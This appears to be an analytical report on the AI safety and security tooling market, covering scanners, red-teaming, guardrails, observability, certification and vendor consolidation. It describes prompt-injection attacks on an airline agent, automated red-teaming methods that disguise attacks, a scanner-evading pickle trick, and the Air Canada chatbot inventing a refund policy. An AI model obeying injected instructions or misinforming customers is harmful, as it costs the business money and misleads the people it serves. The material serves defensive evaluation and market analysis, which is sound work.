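# Whether a fragmented startup market can sustain reliable AI safety tooling

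## What AI safety tools do and what makes them reliable

AI safety tooling consists of products and services that companies buy from outside vendors to test, monitor, restrain or assess their AI systems. It includes AI security tools, which guard those systems against attackers. Many of the vendors are startups only a few years old, and the market is fragmented, meaning that many vendors each hold a small share. New vendors keep arriving, larger firms buy some of them, and others close or change business. A company that relies on a vendor to keep a public-facing system safe may therefore find that the vendor no longer exists in its present form two years later. Whether such a market can supply protection that works, stays up to date and matches its sellers' descriptions depends first on what the tools do.

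### A customer-service agent and two ways it can go wrong

An airline might want an AI agent to handle customer service. Such an agent can take actions as well as talk. These actions may include accessing customer data, triggering workflows, calling other software and escalating cases, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry from Fin, which makes such agents. The airline's agent would look up bookings, explain the fare rules and issue refunds up to some limit.

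In a prompt injection attack, a dishonest customer might type instructions crafted to make the agent ignore its rules and refund a ticket nobody bought. The agent can also do damage without an attacker. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

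*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes these cases by intent. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack. The paper uses an example from computer networks, where a checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals whether noise on the line has garbled it. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can recompute it. Although the two problems look alike to the recipient, protecting against deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

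Lin and colleagues accept that the line between safety and security is less clear in practice. A successful attack can cause the kind of harm that safety work aims to prevent, and an agent that trusts its users too readily (a safety flaw) is easier to attack. Use of the terms also varies, and some official reports count malicious use under safety.

Vendors have a practical reason to sell protection against both attackers and the model's own failures. Every message passes through a filter that sits between the customer and the model, and adding another check there costs little compared with building the filter. Amazon Web Services' *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists "Prompt Attack" with hate, insults and violence among its content filters, and the same product can check an answer against source documents for invented facts. ActiveFence started in safety.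 According to Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a vendor-curated directory, it made its name detecting disinformation, hate and child abuse material, and it now also sells red-teaming and guardrails for AI models.

### Before launch: model scanning and red-teaming

Suppose the airline downloads a freely available model from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, to run on its own servers. (If it rents a model through a developer's interface instead, it has no file to scan.) One common file format, Pickle, stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker who adds an instruction can steal passwords or data as soon as somebody opens the file. Safer formats exist, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June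 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A model scanner lists suspicious operations in a model file. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, an open-source example, reads the file byte by byte without loading it, searches for code signatures it treats as unsafe, and ranks each match by severity from low to critical. Protect AI advises scanning a model before working with it, after training, and again before deployment.

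Scanners of this kind work mostly from lists of functions known to be dangerous, functions known to be safe, or both, and these lists become outdated. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares several scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious files, some of them because of gaps in its list. A rival, ModelAudit, missed two, one of which used a third-party function missing from its list. ModelScan also flagged 16 harmless files for using an ordinary Python function that attackers favor. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, did worse, wrongly flagging 177 of 706 harmless models, a false positive rate of 25.1%.

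The researchers also found a new trick that hides the dangerous function behind a numeric code, so its name never appears in the file. PickleScan flagged the samples they built this way, but ModelScan caught none. Once its maintainers stop work, a scanner fails like this. It keeps reporting no issues, so the airline's engineers see the same message for a malicious file as for a clean one.

Once the airline has installed the model and built the agent, it red-teams the agent, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Much red-teaming is now automated. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a setup in which one language model writes hostile prompts, a second, the target (here the airline's agent), answers them, and a third grades the answers.

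Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the documentation of an open-source framework for this work, describes the process. The customer supplies the agent's address, a description of its purpose, the policies it must follow and a choice of vulnerabilities to test. Modules called plugins write the attacks, such as an attempt to extract another passenger's personal data. Other modules disguise the attacks by encoding the text or spreading the request over several turns of conversation. If an attempt fails, the software uses the agent's earlier answers to write a follow-up, and it continues until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit. It then produces a report that gives each weakness's type, severity and route of attack, along with suggested fixes.

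If nobody updates a red-teaming tool, its reports list fewer problems over time because the customer fixes what the tool finds, but newly invented attacks go untested. Calling a tool open source can obscure that its customers depend on the vendor. In the process Promptfoo documents, the program on the customer's machine requests its attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, so a customer who lost the service would lose part of the tool.

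### At runtime: guardrails and observability

A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs and can block them. In a customer service chatbot, it checks each customer message and each draft reply, then lets the text through, masks part of it (such as a passport number), or blocks it and sends a stock message instead. The AWS product also lets a company forbid whole topics, and one of its examples is investment advice from a bank's chatbot. For Air Canada, the most useful feature might be the check against source documents. Given the real fare rules, such a check would have had a fair chance of catching the discount that the airline's chatbot invented.

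*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an insider account of how a guardrail from the Chinese vendor Sangfor becomes outdated. The guardrail fails when attackers put a familiar request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, or when a plainly worded request involves a kind of harm missing from its training data, as when a bank notices customers getting help with gambling. Under the old process, Sangfor's staff found the attack, labelled new examples, retrained the model and redeployed it. This took 40 to 90 hours per threat, and the team could handle three or four new threats a month.

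Since April 2026 a largely automated system has cut the time to between 16 and 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In its first two months it handled 14 of 15 new threats on its own, roughly double the monthly load the manual team could handle. Sangfor employees helped write the paper, and the figures cover only one vendor's traffic. Still, they suggest that buying a guardrail is more like subscribing to a maintenance service than buying a piece of software. They also suggest that a vendor needs live customers to keep its guardrail effective, since some evidence of new threats comes from customers' traffic and complaints.

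An independent test supports this conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Every model did worse on the new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, while NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model fell from 64.8 to 24.1. The gaps are approximate because there were only 145 new prompts, but a 40-point drop is too large to be due to chance.

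Guardrails miss some faults, so the airline also wants a record of what its agent did. Observability means recording and analysing what an AI system does so that people can find and explain its faults. The agent emits a trace, a structured log of each step, and the observability tool turns traces into searchable histories, charts and alerts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out an open standard for what a trace holds, including the agent's name and version, an identifier for the conversation, the model it called and the amount of text processed. Recording the chat history is optional. An airline that leaves it out could show that its agent talked to a Mr Moffatt on a certain day, but not what he asked.

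OpenTelemetry still marks this standard as in development, and its field names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 on, including one that replaced the field naming the AI provider. Older software may keep using the old names by default, so both sets of names are in use. An outdated dashboard that queries a field missing from new traces shows a blank or a zero, which is easy to mistake for low activity. Datadog engineer Zach Groves, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), lists "silent failures" among the reasons engineers should care about the standard.

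### Governance records and outside assurance

Governance tools keep the records the airline will eventually need to show a regulator, an insurer or a court what it did. Staff and other software enter which agents the company runs, who is responsible for each, what data they access and which tests they passed. The tool then produces inventories, audit trails and checklists of legal requirements.

The law also changes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that an amendment of May 2026 postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that companies still had to start telling customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot. From January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California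 Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses must try to connect Californians stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. A records tool last updated in early 2026 would give the airline the wrong European dates and could easily lack the Californian rule. Nothing would visibly break, because the airline could still complete the tool's outdated checklist.

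Assurance is an outside assessment of whether an AI system or its developer meets stated safety or security requirements. For agents, a prominent example is AIUC-1, a certificate that a venture-backed startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025. The agent's maker gives auditors its documents and lets them test the agent, then receives a report and a certificate. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* describes 51 requirements in six areas and thousands of simulated attacks. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, holds the certificate, so the airline might well come across AIUC-1 in a supplier's sales pitch and never commission an assessment itself.

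Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that AIUC-1 examines how a particular agent behaves under attack. Two certificates companies already know do not, since SOC 2 covers a supplier's general controls and ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. Zeltser has reservations about the scope of AIUC-1, because it does not define "AI agent" and so the supplier chooses which agent, with which tools and data, is audited. He also has reservations about incentives, because the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sells the insurance that its certificate makes available. AIUC-1 combines a yearly audit with quarterly technical retests, but the certificate reflects only the audit. If the supplier swaps in a new model in March, a certificate from January describes a different agent, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest.

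### Who sells these tools, and who pays for them

The airline could buy from startups, platform companies or AI developers. Startups often specialise, but many soon broaden their range. Pillar Security, founded in 2023, already offers discovery of AI systems, red-teaming and guardrails. Platform companies are large established vendors, such as CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, that sell many security or AI products together. They build their own AI protection or buy it, as the email-security company Proofpoint did when it acquired the startup Acuvity in February 2026. Among AI developers, OpenAI's *Red teaming* offers enterprise customers a managed service to find "unsafe, insecure, or policy-violating behavior". AWS, which builds its own models and hosts those of other companies, supplies guardrails alongside the models.

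These suppliers have different reasons to maintain a tool. A startup with one product has to maintain it or fail. A platform company can survive neglecting one product in a large bundle, but it can also fund a product that makes no money. A developer knows its own models better than anyone but has the least reason to publicize their faults. The boundaries between product types are also shifting, enough that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, issues quarterly editions of its maps of the field through its *AI Security Solutions Initiative*.

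Startups of this sort usually rely on venture capital. An investment fund buys shares in the company, which spends the money before it has much income. A seed round pays for a first product. A Series A typically follows once some customers have shown interest, and it pays for selling to many more, as do Series B and later rounds. CRN's *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) lists a $9 million seed round for Pillar Security and a $64 million Series A for Straiker, which secures AI agents. Each fund has a fixed term, commonly around ten years, and has to return money to its own backers by the end. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money has to come from an exit, which means a stock-market listing or, much more often, a sale to a larger company. A small, steady business that looks after its customers for decades is therefore a poor outcome for such a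 fund.

If growth stalls and the startup can't raise another round, it has to sell, shrink or close. Some buyers acquire a startup at that point mainly to get its engineers, whom they move to their own products, and the old product may be discontinued. The airline should therefore expect a venture-backed supplier to change owners, and plan for that when it signs the contract.

### Four conditions of reliability

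An AI safety tool is reliable if it works against current threats, somebody maintains it, the customer can keep it or replace it, and the seller states its limits honestly. Unlike most equipment, it has to change to stay reliable, because a scanner that does exactly what it did last year can miss new attacks.

Buyers need separate evidence that an AI safety tool works and that it will be maintained. A vendor can issue updates every week and still miss most new attacks, so frequent releases show only that the vendor is working on the tool. A tool may also test well today even though its whole team left last month, so evidence about maintenance must cover who will do the work in the future and who will pay them.

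Being able to keep a tool is also of limited value if nobody updates it. Protect AI released ModelScan under a licence that lets anyone go on using and changing the code, so the airline could run its copy indefinitely whatever happened to the company, but it would have to extend the list of dangerous functions itself. A hosted guardrail stays current for as long as the vendor works on it, but stops working when the vendor switches off the servers. The customer wants continuity, which means a tool that still works and receives updates after its vendor is sold or closes. Failing that, it needs to be able to switch to another tool before the gap in protection matters, and at a low enough cost that it doesn't keep a bad tool to avoid the expense.

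Honesty about a tool's limits matters because the seller nearly always knows more about its quality than the buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry. In its description of ModelScan, Protect AI tells users of PyTorch and other common software "This protects you" but gives no figure for the malicious files the tool misses. AariaSec, a startup that watches for hijacked agents, had no revenue when Prompt Security listed it. It publishes a benchmark that includes the kinds of attack on which its own product scores worst. A buyer who read both would learn more about the weaknesses of AariaSec's product than about ModelScan's, and might well hold that against AariaSec.

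## Three views of the market

People who build, fund and buy AI safety tools disagree about what kind of market would keep the tools reliable. Some favor many competing startups. Others expect platform companies to do better once they have bought those startups. A smaller group thinks neither arrangement will help as long as buyers can't tell good tools from bad ones.

### Many competing specialists

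The case for startups is that attackers decide when a security tool has to change. In *Three types of consolidation in cybersecurity*, written for Venture in Security in early 2024, Ross Haleliuk argues that a large vendor can't predict which threats will matter in the distant future and can't afford to build up expertise in all of them. Startups form around new threats as they appear, and large vendors buy the ones whose products they need. Each purchase pays the founders and their investors, which encourages other people to start companies. Haleliuk argues that the number of vendors can grow despite constant mergers because more companies enter the industry each year than leave it by merging.

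SC Media's *Security Money* describes him as the chief executive of a cybersecurity startup and an angel investor, so he stands to gain from the argument, as do most people who make it. The venture firm AllegisCyber argues that defenders must innovate at least as fast as attackers. In *Venture-Backed Startups Pushing the Boundaries of Innovation in Cybersecurity Protection*, from NVCA, the trade association for American venture capital, the investor Ted Schlein claims that small startups do most of the true innovation. He says customers keep buying from established vendors because they mistakenly believe those products keep them safe.

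AI may strengthen the argument. In Venture in Security's *It's complicated*, from around the end of 2023, Haleliuk points out that many of the firms that dominated security when companies ran their own servers failed to adjust to the cloud. They had built their products and business models around the older arrangement, and he thinks today's large vendors could fail with AI in the same way. Dimitri Zabelin of PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, said in Axios' *Cybersecurity's new race* (2026) that small AI-native firms have "a very unique window" to get into the market if established vendors don't adapt. The customers exist, too. Upstarts Media's *These Startups Can Capitalize On AI Security's Coming Boom (And Doom)* reports a 2026 survey of security chiefs at more than 100 large companies, in which 71% had AI agents in production and over half called their protection immature.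 (A venture firm, Notable Capital, ran the survey with Morgan Stanley.)

If this view is right, an airline whose red-teaming vendor closes or is sold should be able to find a good replacement. No single startup has to last, as long as several comparable ones exist at any given time. The duplication that investors complain about may therefore help. Bob Ackerman of Allegis Cyber told Fortune (2023) that much of the investment in cybersecurity is indiscriminate, while the next generation of technology is underfunded. Spark, in *The Argument For More Cybersecurity Startups*, quotes JG Shende of the consultancy Cognizant, who complains that investors fund variations on products they already understand. Funding five near-identical guardrail companies may be a poor use of venture capital, but if one closed, its customers could switch to another.

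Alternative vendors are less useful if they all get bought at once. The venture firm Work-Bench counts six purchases of AI security startups between July 22 and September 16, 2025, including Protect AI, Prompt Security and Lakera. A customer who left Protect AI for Lakera that summer to stay with an independent specialist would have had another large owner to deal with within about two months.

Haleliuk has changed his mind about where the industry is going. *20 years of cybersecurity consolidation*, published in Venture in Security in August 2025, traces how about 200 security companies ended up inside 11. He writes that he used to see this as another cycle, but now expects a few giants to dominate, with less competition and less pressure to innovate. He thinks the giants will still need to buy startups, but will buy fewer and pay less for them. That would weaken the incentive his earlier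 argument depends on.

Haleliuk may have overcorrected. His new argument uses a four-stage model from a *Harvard Business Review* study of more than 1,300 mergers. In the second stage, the three largest firms usually hold between 15% and 45% of a market, and in the third they hold up to 70%. Haleliuk places cybersecurity in the third. But PitchBook (2025) found that 14 publicly traded vendors together took only 18% of the industry's revenue in 2023, which would put the industry near the start of the second stage. PitchBook's count may leave out some of Haleliuk's giants, such as Microsoft and Google, whose main business lies elsewhere, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

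### Absorption into platform companies

The opposing case is that the airline is safer with a supplier that will still exist in five years. A platform company can fund a product that makes no money, and it already has customers. In Venture in Security's *Most cyber companies simply can't scale as fast*, Haleliuk concedes that the best technology rarely beats better distribution, because security buyers have to trust a vendor before they buy. Wide distribution could also improve a guardrail by giving its vendor more traffic to learn from.

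Customers also struggle to run many separate tools. Haleliuk wrote in Venture in Security that some large companies need five to ten people to maintain a single software pipeline that meets its security requirements. He adds that victims could have prevented many known breaches by properly configuring and updating products they already owned. By that reasoning, a mediocre guardrail in software the airline's staff know well might protect the airline better than an excellent one that nobody has time to tune.

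The research firm Forrester applied this argument to AI in the autumn of 2025, after eight large vendors had spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups in 18 months. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* tells security chiefs that the platforms they already use will add model scanning, prompt filtering and controls on agents, so they won't have to combine separate products. Forrester also thinks the startups are sensible to sell, because customers' budgets are tight and a small firm can't build and hire enough to meet every country's demands for local control of technology.

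Forrester writes that these acquisitions "should – not will, but should" be faster to integrate than some others, because the startups are small, have few products and mostly run in the cloud. Its analysts were less hopeful about CrowdStrike's earlier purchase of Adaptive Shield, which secures online business applications. Forrester's *CrowdStrike Acquires SaaS Security Specialist Adaptive Shield* estimated that complete integration would take at least 18 to 24 months, and noted that Palo Alto Networks, Trend Micro and Wiz had all struggled with similar work. During integration, some engineers who might have updated the product will instead be connecting it to the new owner's software.

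The large vendors' reasons for buying these startups should worry customers more than the delay. According to Forrester, the vendors wanted new products, expert staff and signs of early sales, but most of all they wanted to avoid being the only major vendor without an AI security story. A vendor achieves that as soon as it announces the deal, so it needs another reason to keep paying for maintenance three years later.

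In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler, which makes observability tools for AI agents, and Dreadnode, which makes red-teaming software. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, argues that keeping attackers out was the old business and that safety, with "a human in control" of the AI, is the bigger opportunity (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). The same week, he introduced a "kill switch" that sits outside the model and lets a person stop any agent. Kurtz reasons that companies will use more agents as they become more certain they can stop them. If he's right, CrowdStrike will keep earning money from these controls and will have a reason to keep them working.

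He calls Fiddler's product "the flight recorder for every agent", and it will become Falcon Observe, part of CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. CrowdStrike (2026) promises that customers will be able to see what each agent did, understand why, and prove that it stayed within its task. Alspach (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* that CrowdStrike also expects the purchases to improve SafeMind, its AI models for defenders. That gives CrowdStrike a reason to keep both teams employed, though not necessarily on the products their current customers bought.

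On this view, large buyers will maintain and improve the tools they acquire. CrowdStrike's purchases are a good test, because Otto's report records what the products could do before the acquisitions. Fiddler works with agents built on LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock and Google's ADK, and Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods. CrowdStrike expects to close the deals by the end of January 2027. Two years later, a customer could check whether Falcon Observe still supports all those frameworks and whether the list of attacks has grown.

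In Venture in Security, Haleliuk argues that platforms assembled from separately built startups often combine incompatible technologies and accumulate neglected code. A large platform is also an attractive target, since an attacker who breaks it gets past many defenses at once. NAND Research is less critical of CrowdStrike's 2025 purchase of the AI security startup Pangea, but also warns that integration could disrupt existing customers. These concerns are reasons for doubt, but they are not evidence that acquired AI tools have deteriorated.

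Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* forecasts that more than 60% of enterprises will use an "AI security platform" by 2030, up from less than 10% in 2025. Startups can also sell these platforms, so the forecast doesn't show that large vendors will own them.

### Buyers who can't judge what they buy

Debate Security, an independent group of industry experts, concluded in 2020 that security technology fails for reasons that are more economic than technical. techUK's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Report* (2020) sets out the reasoning, which rests on more than 100 interviews. Buyers can't evaluate the products, so vendors have little incentive to make them work as well as they promise. (Garrison Technology, itself a security vendor, paid for the author's time.)

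The theory comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose a good guardrail costs its vendor $80,000 a year per customer to keep current, while a weak one costs $20,000 because its vendor does little work on it. The airline would pay $100,000 for the good one and $30,000 for the weak one if it could tell them apart. It can't, and it believes half the guardrails on sale are good, so it will pay at most the average, $65,000. At that price the careful vendor loses $15,000 on each customer and the careless one makes $45,000. The careful vendor cuts its research or leaves the market. Buyers then realise fewer of the remaining guardrails are good, and the price they will pay falls towards $30,000.

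In a milder case, good maintenance costs only $50,000. Both vendors survive and sell at the same price, but the vendor with the weak guardrail earns three times as much.

The calculation is the same whether the airline chooses among fifty startups or buys from one platform company. Fifty startups give it more guardrails to choose from, but it still can't rank them. A platform company can afford good maintenance, but if customers can't tell good maintenance from poor, it can save $60,000 a year per customer by doing less.

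Buyers of most products eventually learn how good they are, but a guardrail is harder to judge. A year with no reported incidents may mean that it stopped every attack or that nobody noticed the ones it missed. Haleliuk agrees with this part of the diagnosis. He writes in Venture in Security that buyers find it hard and often impossible to test vendors' claims, and that in some categories they buy the product just to meet a requirement. His example is antivirus software, where by 2024 few customers cared whose product they were running.

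AI tools fit the theory badly in one respect, though. Akerlof's seller knows the car is a lemon, but a guardrail vendor can't know how its product will handle an attack nobody has invented yet. Scores on familiar prompts may mislead both the vendor and its customers, since NVIDIA's guardrail model scored far lower when researchers wrote new prompts. Making vendors disclose what they know would then help less than having someone else run new tests.

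Debate Security recommends independent testing with published results. It calls for common standards for the tests rather than for the technology, so that testing can keep up as products change. But the first vendor to publish results is at a disadvantage, as AariaSec may be with its candid benchmark. techUK therefore puts the responsibility on buyers, who would have to demand results from every vendor before trusting any of them.

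Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make a related case for auditing AI systems, alongside insurance, purchasing standards and checks by investors. They use a formula for what a risky AI project is worth to a company:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible returns are spread, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose the airline expects its agent to save $2 million a year with a standard deviation of $1.5 million, and λ is 1. The agent is then worth $0.5 million. If a trusted audit cuts the standard deviation to $0.5 million, the agent is worth $1.5 million, although the agent itself has not changed. The airline therefore has a commercial reason to want an audit, even if no law requires one.

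But a lax audit has the same effect if the airline believes it. The formula counts reassurance as a benefit, and a company under pressure to launch may be happy to get it cheaply. The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it explicitly, so harm to a passenger whose data leaks counts only to the extent that the airline pays for it. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone can't adequately protect society.

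An auditor's income can also depend on the companies it audits. Tomei and colleagues describe "private regulators" that compete to sell their services to the firms they oversee, and a firm that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Even analysts' opinions may reach buyers through a seller. Palo Alto Networks, which tells buyers that organisations are turning away from standalone tools, hosts Gartner's platform forecast on its site. Microsoft's marketing site carries *Generative AI Defense* (2025), a guide to vendors by the analyst Jonathan Care. A vendor is unlikely to circulate a document that makes it look bad, though that doesn't make either of these wrong.

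If this third group is right, weak tools will sell as well as good ones in either kind of market. The group would be wrong if customers reliably left vendors that do badly in independent tests.

### Jonathan Care's forecast by category

Care's answer depends on the product. He works at the analyst firm KuppingerCole and earlier, at Gartner, defined the market for fraud detection. Zorz (2026) interviewed him in October 2026 for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*.

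He expects model scanning to become a feature of larger products, along with AI bills of materials and most posture management. An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software that make up an AI system. If somebody finds malicious code in a public model, the airline can check the list to see whether any of its agents contain that model. Posture management means finding a company's AI systems and checking how they are set up. It might reveal that a customer-service agent can read the payroll database. Latio's *AI Security Market Report* (2025) includes both bills of materials and checks on code and data pipelines in posture management.

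Care thinks this work belongs in the software companies already use to secure their cloud systems and data or to build programs. Some of it is already there. For example, Prompt Security lists Upwind, a cloud security company that has extended its platform to include AI bills of materials and posture management.

Zeltser offers a partial check on the forecast. He and Sounil Yu keep a catalog of products that defend AI systems, which listed 239 products when he analysed it. He found that established vendors had moved quickly into areas close to what they already protected, such as AI-generated code, training data and the computers on which AI runs, which fits what Care says about posture management. Protection for the models themselves is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because Zeltser says startups and established vendors are still competing for that area.

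Care also says that standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time". He expects it to be absorbed into gateways, the programs that route all of a company's traffic to its AI models, and into the model developers' own guardrails. XAnge, a venture investor, objects that AI security can't be left to the developers, because no general model will understand and enforce each organisation's own policies. The two positions are compatible. An instruction to ignore all previous rules looks much the same at an airline and a bank, so a model developer can learn to catch it for everyone, but whether a particular passenger may have a $400 refund depends on the airline's rules.

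Care thinks that second kind of question will support a lasting category. He has in mind a product that decides, while an agent is running, what the agent may do and on whose behalf. Before the airline's agent issued the refund, such a product would check that the booking existed, that the person in the chat had made it, and that the amount was within the agent's limit. It could then allow the payment, block it or ask a member of staff. Even if an injected instruction fooled the model, the product would stop the refund.

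His reason is that fraud detection developed the same way. At first, he recalls, fraud fell between the payments, risk and IT teams, and nobody had a budget for it. Vendors sold partial answers. One product recognised a customer's device, another applied fixed rules, and a third looked for unusual behaviour. Fraud detection became a market when buyers realised they had to combine these signals and decide about each payment as it happened. Care sees today's guardrails, prompt filters and discovery tools as similar partial answers.

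The comparison works well for the refund, because a decision made just before the money leaves can still prevent the loss, and several weak signals are more useful when combined. It works less well for much of what agents do. A payment has an amount, a payer and a recipient, but the industry hasn't yet settled on a standard record for agent actions such as sending an email, searching a database or rewriting a file.

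A bigger difference is how easily sellers and buyers learn of mistakes. When a fraudulent card payment goes through, the cardholder usually complains, so the seller of the detection system learns that it missed one. The buyer can add up the losses and measure in money how well a good product works. If an agent shows one passenger's travel plans to another, the airline may never hear about it. As the fraud market grew, this feedback was a partial remedy for the problem that Debate Security describes, but many agent products will have no such remedy.

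A product category can also outlast the independent companies that started it. Zorz reports that Care cites Cisco buying Astrix, 1Password buying Apono and Check Point moving to buy Cyata as signs that consolidation has begun. All three deals concern the identities and permissions of agents and other machines, which is the information a product needs to determine what an agent may do for whom. CrowdStrike's kill switch also acts while an agent is running. Care may well be right that runtime decisions will remain a distinct product, but the airline may still buy that product from a platform company.

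Work-Bench prefers a comparison with cloud security. Dome9, Evident.io and RedLock started between 2010 and 2015, when customers weren't yet sure what securing the cloud involved, and Palo Alto Networks bought two of them in 2018. Wiz started in 2020, about 14 years after Amazon's first major cloud services, and became the leader. Work-Bench concludes that the defining AI security company probably doesn't exist yet, though it has a financial interest in that view because it invests in new companies. If Work-Bench is right, today's vendors of runtime controls are early entrants that will mostly be sold or replaced. Google's purchase of Wiz also gives some support to the case for platforms.

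Haleliuk had already given a reason to doubt that AI will repeat this history. In Venture in Security, he explains that Wiz could grow quickly because a few cloud providers offered good access to their data and the main ideas of security were already well understood. When he wrote, nobody knew what AI systems would look like a year later. By 2026 the emphasis had moved from models to agents, and a startup founded to protect models had to learn to protect agents. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* reports that Geordie AI, which finds a company's agents and monitors what they do, won the year's best-known contest for security startups. That is mildly encouraging for Care, although winning a contest doesn't show that customers will renew their contracts.

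### Questions of fact that divide the views

The case for many startups depends on whether a customer that loses its vendor can switch quickly to one of several comparable products that are still independent. A long list of vendors offers little security if switching takes a year, or if the alternatives have all been sold in the same few months. The number of companies in the market isn't enough to show whether customers have this protection, because many of those companies may do something else or may be about to run out of money.

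For platform companies, the important evidence is how long they keep updating an acquired product after the deal is announced, and whether they keep supporting customers who want only that product. Earlier cybersecurity mergers are old enough to provide this evidence, but most of the AI deals are not. The difficulty of switching also matters, since a customer that can't easily leave has little power to demand good maintenance.

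The third group's claim depends on whether quality affects sales. If tools that do better in independent tests win more customers or higher prices, competition is rewarding quality to some extent, and the argument over startups versus platforms is worth having. Otherwise, a change of owner could leave protection as weak as before, and it would matter a great deal whether assessors ever publish bad results about the companies that pay them.

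## Vendor numbers, funding and acquisitions in AI security

In October 2026, Prompt Security's directory listed 457 AI security vendors in 14 categories, nearly twice as many as Zeltser and Yu's catalog. With that many vendors, a customer who lost one would seem to have hundreds of alternatives, but Prompt Security isn't a neutral source. It sells guardrails itself, and since 2025 it has belonged to SentinelOne, a platform company that competes with many of the listed firms.

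Some of those firms also have another main business. AGAT Software was founded in 2006 and spent about a decade on compliance tools for workplace communications. AccuKnox protects cloud servers and has added AI features. Frontegg, which manages customer logins for other companies' software, built agen.co, so that entry is closer to a new product than a new company. Acuvity still had an entry eight months after Proofpoint bought it.

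The airline needs to know how many of the directory's 457 entries could replace its guardrail. Five of the first 16 entries alphabetically are listed under guardrails. AariaSec doesn't keep the text of agents' conversations, so it wouldn't catch an invented bereavement discount. Acuvity belongs to Proofpoint, and AGAT's firewall mainly controls how employees use tools such as ChatGPT. That leaves ActiveFence and AI Aramid, which only started in 2026. If the rest of the directory is similar, it contains about 57 real candidates. Sixteen entries are a tiny sample, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from under ten to about 175, but that is still far fewer than 457.

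Eight of the same 16 companies started in 2025 or 2026, and seven list no outside funding. Because the sample comes from the start of the alphabet, it probably makes the market look younger than it is, since a company with "agent" or "AI" at the front of its name is likely to be new. Still, starting one of these companies is evidently easy. The list doesn't show whether many of them have customers or how large each one's market share is.

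Counts of AI assurance firms also include many non-specialists. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that only 84 of the 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain specialised in it.

### Why the funding totals disagree

Published funding totals for 2024 and 2025 differ by a factor of more than eight. Software Strategies Blog's *AI Security market 2025 funding data, top startups, and the ServiceNow factor* counts $8.5 billion for 175 AI security startups over the two years. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* gives $369 million for 2024 and $626 million for 2025, or about $1 billion in total.

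Most of the gap arises because "AI security" can mean securing AI or using AI to secure something else. In Software Strategies Blog's analysis of data from Crunchbase, a database of startup funding, the largest category is network security, with $1.9 billion. Another $1.2 billion went to companies that detect attacks or automate the work of security teams. Six identity companies raised $990 million, including $700 million raised by Saviynt. Only 13 of the 175 companies specialise in securing AI systems, and they raised $414 million, less than 5% of the total. That figure is slightly too high for AI safety tooling, since one of the 13 detects deepfakes and another trains people to withstand AI-generated attacks.

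The same ambiguity appears in PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025), where "AI cyber" startups are companies that use AI to find threats. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) reports $3.6 billion in funding for just ten "agentic AI security" startups. Cyera, which protects company data, and Saviynt account for roughly $2.8 billion of that funding.

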